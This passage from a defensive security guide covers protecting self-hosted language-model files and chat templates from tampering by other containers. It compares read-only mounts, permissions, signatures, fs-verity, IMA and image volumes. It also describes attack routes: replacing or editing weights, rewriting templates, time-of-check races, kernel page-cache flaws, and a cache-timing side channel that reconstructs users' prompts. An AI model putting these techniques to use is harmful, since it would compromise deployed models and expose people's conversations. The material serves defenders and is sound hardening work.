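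Production tools differ in how they treat the model directory. In the 2024 and 2025 releases of KServe, open-source software for running inference servers on Kubernetes, a separate container downloads the model to the pod's temporary storage before the inference server starts. The server then mounts that storage read-only at `/mnt/models`. Few Docker guides for beginners include this two-container arrangement.

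The temporary storage is deleted with the pod, so an altered copy of the model would not survive when the pod is replaced. But every new pod has to download the model again, which can take many minutes if the model is large. Operators can avoid this by keeping the model on a persistent volume, which KServe also mounts read-only unless the operator changes a setting. As with Docker, a notebook in another pod can still change the model if that pod mounts the same volume with write access.

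The vLLM project's *production stack* is a set of ready-made Kubernetes settings (a Helm chart). In versions from 2025, it attached a persistent volume at `/data` and left the volume writable because vLLM downloads models there. The Docker commands leave the Hugging Face cache writable for the same reason. A chart with "production" in its name can therefore have the same writable model storage as a development setup, though it also provides features a laptop doesn't need, such as routing requests among several servers.

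Such charts usually request the volume in ReadWriteOnce mode, which allows only one machine to mount it but lets several pods on that machine write to it at the same time. Kubernetes also has a stricter mode, ReadWriteOncePod, which limits the volume to a single pod. A team that runs its inference server and notebooks on one GPU machine might wrongly assume from the name that ReadWriteOnce prevents both from writing to the volume.

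Both KServe's read-only mount and the vLLM chart's writable one comply with the Restricted level of the Pod Security Standards. The default vLLM image would violate that level because it runs as root, but an operator could fix that without changing the volume.

Red Hat has a hardening checklist for model servers on OpenShift AI, its platform built on Kubernetes and KServe. Red Hat recommends requiring an API key or a login at the gateway and limiting which programs can reach vLLM over the network. It also recommends getting adapters from a private registry and identifying them by their hash. The checklist doesn't include a check for whether the model storage is writable.

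One of Red Hat's sample configurations loads an approved adapter from `/mnt/adapters/approved-v1.2.3`, with a comment that describes the adapter as pinned by its hash. But the path contains only a version number. Anyone who can write to that directory could replace the adapter and keep the name, and nothing in the command would make vLLM check the contents.

vLLM's source code includes a warning to use the environment variable that enables runtime adapter loading only for local development. Yet Red Hat reports that the variable is "not unusual" in production configurations copied from development or staging systems without review. Red Hat gives no figures and sells tools that detect the problem, but its account is plausible because the copied configuration works in production.

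Those tools can block a server from starting if it has the variable set. Administrators can write similar rules for mounts, so that Kubernetes rejects an inference server whose model storage is writable. They would also have to apply the rule to notebooks and other pods that share the storage, and exempt whatever downloads the models.

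## Which protections work and what each one misses

Most protections for a model file block one route to it but leave another open. Some need only one line in a Compose file, while others require a signing key, a suitable file system or a recent version of Kubernetes.

### Read-only mounts

The kernel blocks every write made through a read-only mount, regardless of the file's permission bits or who is writing. If llama-server on the example server had one, an intruder in its container could no longer make changes that survive an upgrade, and the built-in tools could no longer edit the model.

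A read-only mount restricts only the container that has it. If the company makes only llama-server's mount read-only, the intruder can still replace the file through the notebook's mount, and llama-server will load the replacement at its next start. This is an easy mistake to make because the inference server is the obvious container to protect.

Docker documents two cases in which the `:ro` option doesn't fully protect a bind mount. On Linux kernels older than 5.12, it doesn't cover other mounts inside the directory, so a second disk mounted there for the larger models, for example, stays writable. Docker also ignores `:ro` for bind mounts in "services", which probably means Swarm, its system for running containers across several machines, and not Compose. Operators can check which mode Docker applied with `docker inspect`, which lists a read-only mount as `"RW": false`.

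The main cost is that the server can no longer download models, so another program has to.

llama-server has another way to keep its built-in tools away from the model. Debian's *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*, the manual page of August 2026, lists an experimental option that runs the tools in a separate Docker container. But if llama-server is itself in a container, it would presumably need access to the Docker daemon to start another one, and that access amounts to root on the host. A read-only mount is safer.

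### Separate accounts and stricter permissions

An operator can let one account download and own the models while the inference server runs under another account that can only read them. With mode 0644 on the files and 0755 on the directories, the server's account can't edit or replace a model. This also works for programs that run directly on the host, where there is no mount to restrict.

The account that downloads models can still change any of them, so it should be used only for downloading. On the example server, the chat interface downloads the models and also handles requests from twenty employees. A flaw in any of its features could give an intruder write access to the models.

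File permissions also don't stop a process running as root in a container, which ignores them under ordinary Docker, or any other container that runs under the owner's UID. They are a good second layer behind read-only mounts, for instance when somebody later adds a container and forgets `:ro`.

Linux has a stronger setting, the immutable attribute. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, it prevents anyone from renaming or deleting a file or changing its contents, owner or mode. Removing the attribute requires a capability that Docker does not give containers by default, so even root in a default container cannot remove it. An attacker may still be able to rename the folder that holds the file and create a new folder under the old name, so the administrator should set the attribute on that folder too. Every model update then requires root on the host, which is a small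 burden if the company changes models twice a year.

### A login for the management interface

llama-server can require an API key, but by default it doesn't. A key is useful even if the server accepts only local connections, because llama-server's default settings let scripts from any website send it requests through the user's browser and read the replies. When an operator enables the built-in tools, Debian notes, the default narrows to pages served from the same computer.

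Ollama's local interface has no built-in login, so the operator has to put a reverse proxy in front of it, a program that receives each request and forwards only those with a valid password. The proxy can't block programs that connect to Ollama directly, as the notebook could on Compose's default network, so Ollama needs a separate network that only the proxy can reach.

A password also doesn't separate using a model from managing it. The chat interface needs the password to send the employees' questions, so an intruder who got into the interface could use the password to rewrite a chat template. A stricter proxy passes on chat requests and refuses those that create, copy, download or delete models. Administrators then have to manage models from the host instead of in the browser.

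None of this affects a program with a writable mount, which can change the files without sending a request.

### Keeping the chat template elsewhere

llama-server normally takes the chat template from the GGUF file, but an operator can supply a separate template file with the `--chat-template-file` option. If the other containers cannot write to that file, editing the template inside the GGUF file has no effect on chat requests. One option therefore blocks the template attack.

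The operator has to supply a new template with each new model, and an unsuitable template will make the answers worse. The option doesn't protect the weights.

### Hashes and signatures

Checking the model file's hash against a known value is fast enough to do at every start, since reading a five-gigabyte file at 500 megabytes per second takes ten seconds. The known value has to be stored somewhere the attacker cannot write. If it is in a text file next to the model in the shared volume, the attacker could change both.

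A signature solves part of this problem. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature can be stored next to the model, because an attacker who alters the model can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The verifier's copy of the public key still needs protection.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group under the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model directory, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It saves the signature separately, so it works for GGUF, which has no signature field. Signers can use their own key or Sigstore. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate after the signer logs in with an existing account, and it records the signature in a public log.

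With Sigstore, the verifier has to specify whose signature to expect, because anyone with an account can sign an altered model. If whoever quantized the model did not sign it, the company can check the file against the published hash once and then sign it with its own key, which should not be kept on the example server.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have signed a model that already contained a backdoor. An attacker can also put back an older version whose signature is still valid. The operator also has to make sure the signature is checked. Debian's manual page for llama-server lists no option to verify a hash or a signature, so the check needs a separate script that runs before the server starts.

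### The gap between checking and loading

A start-up script can check the right file and still start the server with the wrong one:

1. The script opens `model.gguf`, reads it and finds that the hash matches.
2. An intruder in the notebook renames an altered copy to `model.gguf`.
3. The script starts llama-server, which opens the file by name and loads the altered copy.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The gap may last less than a second, but Linux can notify a program when another one closes a file, so the intruder has a good chance of acting in time.

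When a server memory-maps the model file, an in-place edit can change the model at any time while the server runs, even months after the check.

The operator can close the gap by copying the model to storage that no other program can write to, hashing the copy and loading that copy. Hashing has to come after copying, because a hash of the original doesn't cover changes made during copying. This uses extra disk space and adds about a minute to start-up.

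### Hashes in Ollama and the Hugging Face cache

Ollama and the Hugging Face cache don't check the contents of stored files every time they load a model, even though both name those files by hash.

Ollama hashes each new file after downloading it and rejects the file if the hash does not match the expected value. As of its 2025 source code, Ollama did not repeat this check when it loaded the model, and it skipped both the download and the check if a file with the right name was already there. An administrator who suspected tampering and pulled the model again would therefore have kept the altered file unless they had deleted the model first.

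Checking the hash at load would stop an attacker who edits a stored file, but not one who edits Ollama's manifest, the file that lists which stored files make up a model. The attacker could save a new template under its own correct hash and change the manifest to point to it, and the check would pass because every file still matches the hash in its name. A request to `/api/create` has the same result. To detect either change, the administrator has to record the manifest's hashes somewhere else and compare them with the current manifest.

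Recent versions of Hugging Face's command-line tool include `hf cache verify`, which compares cached files with the checksums on Hugging Face's site. Comparing a file's hash with its name by hand works only for large files. Small files, such as the configuration, are named by their hash in Git, the version-control program. Git adds a short header before hashing, so an ordinary hash tool gives a different result even if the file is unaltered.

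### fs-verity

fs-verity is a Linux feature that makes the kernel itself check a file's contents. An administrator turns it on for one file, and the file becomes permanently read-only. Nobody can open it for writing or truncate it, even if its permission bits allow it. On the example server, this would stop the root user in the chat interface's container from editing the model in place.

The kernel splits the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until one block is left. The result is a Merkle tree, whose top hash depends on every byte of the file. With the SHA-256 hash function, 128 hashes fit into a block, so a five-gigabyte model gives these numbers:

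| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Model data | 1,220,704 |
| First level of hashes | 9,537 |
| Second level | 75 |
| Top | 1 |

The tree takes up about 39 megabytes, less than one percent of the model. When the kernel loads a block from disk, it checks only the hashes on the path from that block to the top of the tree, and it can stop at the first hash block it has already verified. These checks also cover memory-mapped reads. If the data don't match, a server that has mapped the file receives a SIGBUS signal and normally crashes, which is better than answering from altered weights.

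The kernel also provides a digest that identifies the whole file. Retrieving it takes the same short time for any file size, so a script could compare it with a recorded value every minute without reading five gigabytes each time.

But fs-verity doesn't stop anyone from renaming or deleting the file, so the intruder in the notebook could still replace it with an unprotected one. According to the Linux kernel documentation, trusted software has to check the digest and reject files that don't have one. llama-server lists no such check, so the operator would need a start-up script to do it and a directory that other programs can't write to. With both in place, the gap after the check also closes, because nobody can edit the checked file.

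fs-verity works only on file systems that support it. These include ext4, f2fs and btrfs, although an administrator has to enable it on ext4 first. XFS, the default on Red Hat's systems, still lacked support in January, when a developer called that support "upcoming" in Openwall's *[PATCH 04/11] fsverity* (2026). A copy of a protected file is also unprotected until someone turns on fs-verity for the copy.

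### dm-verity and IMA

dm-verity applies the same method to a whole disk partition or disk image. It covers the directories as well as the files, and the file system on it is read-only, so nobody can replace a model by renaming. The price is that every change of model requires a new image. This suits a device that a manufacturer ships with a fixed model, and it would annoy the company with the example server, whose developer tries new models every week.

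The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) applies one policy to the whole system. The policy determines which files the kernel hashes and whether it logs the result or refuses to open a file without a valid signature. Unlike fs-verity, IMA can therefore reject an unsigned replacement even if llama-server doesn't check the file.

IMA policies often focus on programs, so an administrator has to add a rule for model files. IMA normally checks a file when a program opens it. If someone edits a mapped file afterwards, IMA can log the conflict, but the running model may already have changed. IMA can use fs-verity's digests instead of hashing the whole file, and the combination covers both replacement and later edits. But this requires signing every model, and a mistake in the policy can block files the system needs.

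### Models in container images

A company can also package a model as a container image. Containers can't change the image, and its digest identifies the exact contents. Docker users can copy the model into the inference server's own image, so the notebook can't reach the file. Any edits an intruder makes inside the server's container are lost when the container is removed, and a read-only root filesystem prevents those edits.

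Kubernetes has a more convenient form, the image volume, which attaches an image's contents to a pod as a directory. The server and the model can then have separate images, so upgrading one doesn't mean rebuilding the other. Kubernetes (2024) introduced the feature as an early test version in August 2024, with AI among its intended uses. It moved to beta in April 2025 but remained off by default because, according to Kubernetes (2025), some of the programs that run containers did not fully support it. According to Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod*, it is now stable and on by default in version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) released on 22 April 2026. The program that runs containers on each machine still has to support the feature.

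Unlike persistent volumes, image volumes are read-only for every pod.

An attacker can instead try to change which image the pods load. Kubernetes' *KEP-5365* notes that operators can specify an image by tag, which is a name such as `v2`, or by digest. Anyone who can publish to the registry can move a tag to a different image, and the next pod may load it. Specifying the image by digest prevents this, but someone who can edit the pod's configuration can still change the digest. The image also keeps any backdoor that was in the model file when the company packaged it.

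The main drawbacks are the extra storage and time required. Each new model requires building and uploading an image of several gigabytes, and each machine has to download it before its first pod can start.

### Loading without a shared mapping

If llama-server copies the weights into memory instead of mapping the file, later edits to the file don't affect the running server, but the server loads them the next time it starts.

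Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *I Know What You Said* that turning off memory mapping in llama.cpp increased loading latency by 17 percent. It also increased memory use by nearly 32 percent when two or more instances of a model ran at once, because each instance needed its own copy of the weights instead of sharing one. The example server runs one instance, so the memory figure does not apply to it directly.

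The researchers had a different reason to avoid mapping. They showed that a program with only read access to the model file can work out other people's prompts and the model's answers. For each token, the server reads one row of the input embedding. A spy program that has mapped the same file can time its own reads of those rows. A fast read suggests that the server has just used the row, because the row is still in the processor's cache. The researchers trained language models to turn the resulting noisy list of tokens into text.

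In tests on llama.cpp, the attack reconstructed text that was on average 94.8 percent similar to the model's real answers, character by character, and 82.7 percent similar to the users' prompts. It also worked on nine other programs, including Ollama and LocalAI. Using a GPU did not protect nine of the ten programs, because they still looked up tokens on the CPU.

A read-only mount keeps the notebook from changing the model, but an intruder in the notebook may still be able to read the employees' conversations. Gao and colleagues tested separate processes and did not report a test across containers, but containers on one Linux host share cached files in the same way. The notebook is safer with its own copy of the model, or with no access to the production model. Turning off memory mapping in llama-server also removes the shared memory that the attack depends on, unless the operating system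 merges identical pages to save space.

### Kernel flaws that change cached files

The kernel enforces all these protections, but several kernel flaws have let a process change the cached pages of a file it was only allowed to read.

The best-known early case is Dirty Pipe, from 2022, which affected kernels from version 5.8. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the kernel did not reset a setting on the buffers it uses to pass data between programs, which let an attacker overwrite cached pages of read-only files.

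Its successor is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). An optimisation from 2017 let the kernel's encryption code write its results into memory it should only have read from. An ordinary user could exploit this to change four chosen bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file they could read. Microsoft (2026) reported that almost every Linux distribution since 2017 was vulnerable until patched, and that an attack could cross from one container to another. Microsoft had seen mostly testing at that point, but about a week later The Hacker News (2026) reported active exploitation.

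Attackers have used the flaw mainly to gain root access by changing the cached copy of a system program. There are no reports of anyone using it on a model, but it should work on a mapped GGUF file. A read-only mount, strict permissions or an image volume would not prevent this. fs-verity would probably miss the change too, because it verifies data as it enters the page cache and doesn't check it again.

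Such a change would be hard to investigate. The kernel doesn't mark the page as changed, so it never writes it to disk. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' own description, explains that a hash tool can detect the altered contents only while they are in the cache. After a reboot, the file is clean again. Restarting only llama-server would not help, since the new process would probably get the same cached pages.

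An attacker who exploits such a flaw can usually become root and has little need to alter a model. Updating the kernel fixes the flaw. Until they update, administrators can disable the affected encryption module, which the discoverers expect to cause no noticeable problems on most systems.

More flaws of this type followed within weeks. Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag on 7 May, and a message on Openwall (2026) announced Fragnesia on 13 May. By July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* had nine entries for the year. All nine had patches, and not all involved the page cache. Theori found Copy Fail in about an hour of scanning with an AI tool, after a human researcher had suggested where to look, so flaws of this kind may keep turning up quickly.

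Running the notebook in a virtual machine gives it a separate kernel and page cache, which blocks these attacks on the model. But Januscape, a flaw on the university's list, lets an attacker escape from a virtual machine to the host.

### Which routes each protection closes

The table assumes that the attacker controls another container on the same machine, with a writable mount unless the protection removes it.

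| Protection | Editing in place | Replacing the file | Request to Ollama's interface | Page-cache flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mount for the inference server only | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Read-only mounts for all other containers | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Strict permissions | Open to container root | Open to container root | Open | Open |
| Immutable attribute on the file and its folder | Closed | Closed | Open if Ollama can write its manifests | Open |
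| Login | Open | Open | Closed to programs without the password | Open |
| Hash or signature check at start-up | Detects earlier edits only | Detects earlier replacements only | Detects changes if it includes the manifest | Unreliable |
| fs-verity without a digest check | Closed | Open | Open | Probably open |
| dm-verity or an image volume | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Loading without mapping | Closed for the running model | Open at the next start | Open | Closed for the running model |

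### The example server, rearranged

The company can close the route through the shared volume by changing three mounts and adding one container.

| Container | Mount before | Mount after |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Models volume, writable | Models volume, read-only |
| Chat interface | Models volume, writable | None |
| Notebook | Models volume, writable | A volume of its own, writable |
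| Downloader (new) | – | Models volume, writable |

The chat interface needed the volume only to download models, which the downloader now does instead. The downloader contains only a download program. An administrator starts it when the company wants a new model and removes it afterwards. Employees notice no difference, but administrators can no longer install a model from the browser.

The notebook needs its own copy of any model the developer wants to test, which takes about five more gigabytes. If disk space is short, the company can give the notebook a read-only mount of the models volume and a separate volume for its output. This still prevents changes to the model, but the eavesdropping attack remains possible.

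The company has to make the changes in the right order. Changing the mounts means recreating all three containers, and llama-server will then load whatever file has the model's name. If an intruder has already replaced the model and is waiting for a restart, the repair itself would put the altered copy into service. The administrator should therefore:

1. stop the notebook and the chat interface;
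2. compare the model's hash with the published value;
3. set the directory's mode back from 0777 to 0755;
4. recreate the containers with the new mounts.

If colleagues want to use a model the developer has converted, an administrator can start the downloader with the notebook's volume also mounted read-only and copy the file across. But a malicious package in the notebook could have altered that file, so it is safer to repeat the conversion in a clean container from the publisher's original weights.

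After these changes, a malicious package in the notebook can no longer reach the model file, but it can still send requests to llama-server, including ones that crash it. Putting the notebook on a separate Compose network blocks those requests, but the developer then has to test against a second copy of the server.
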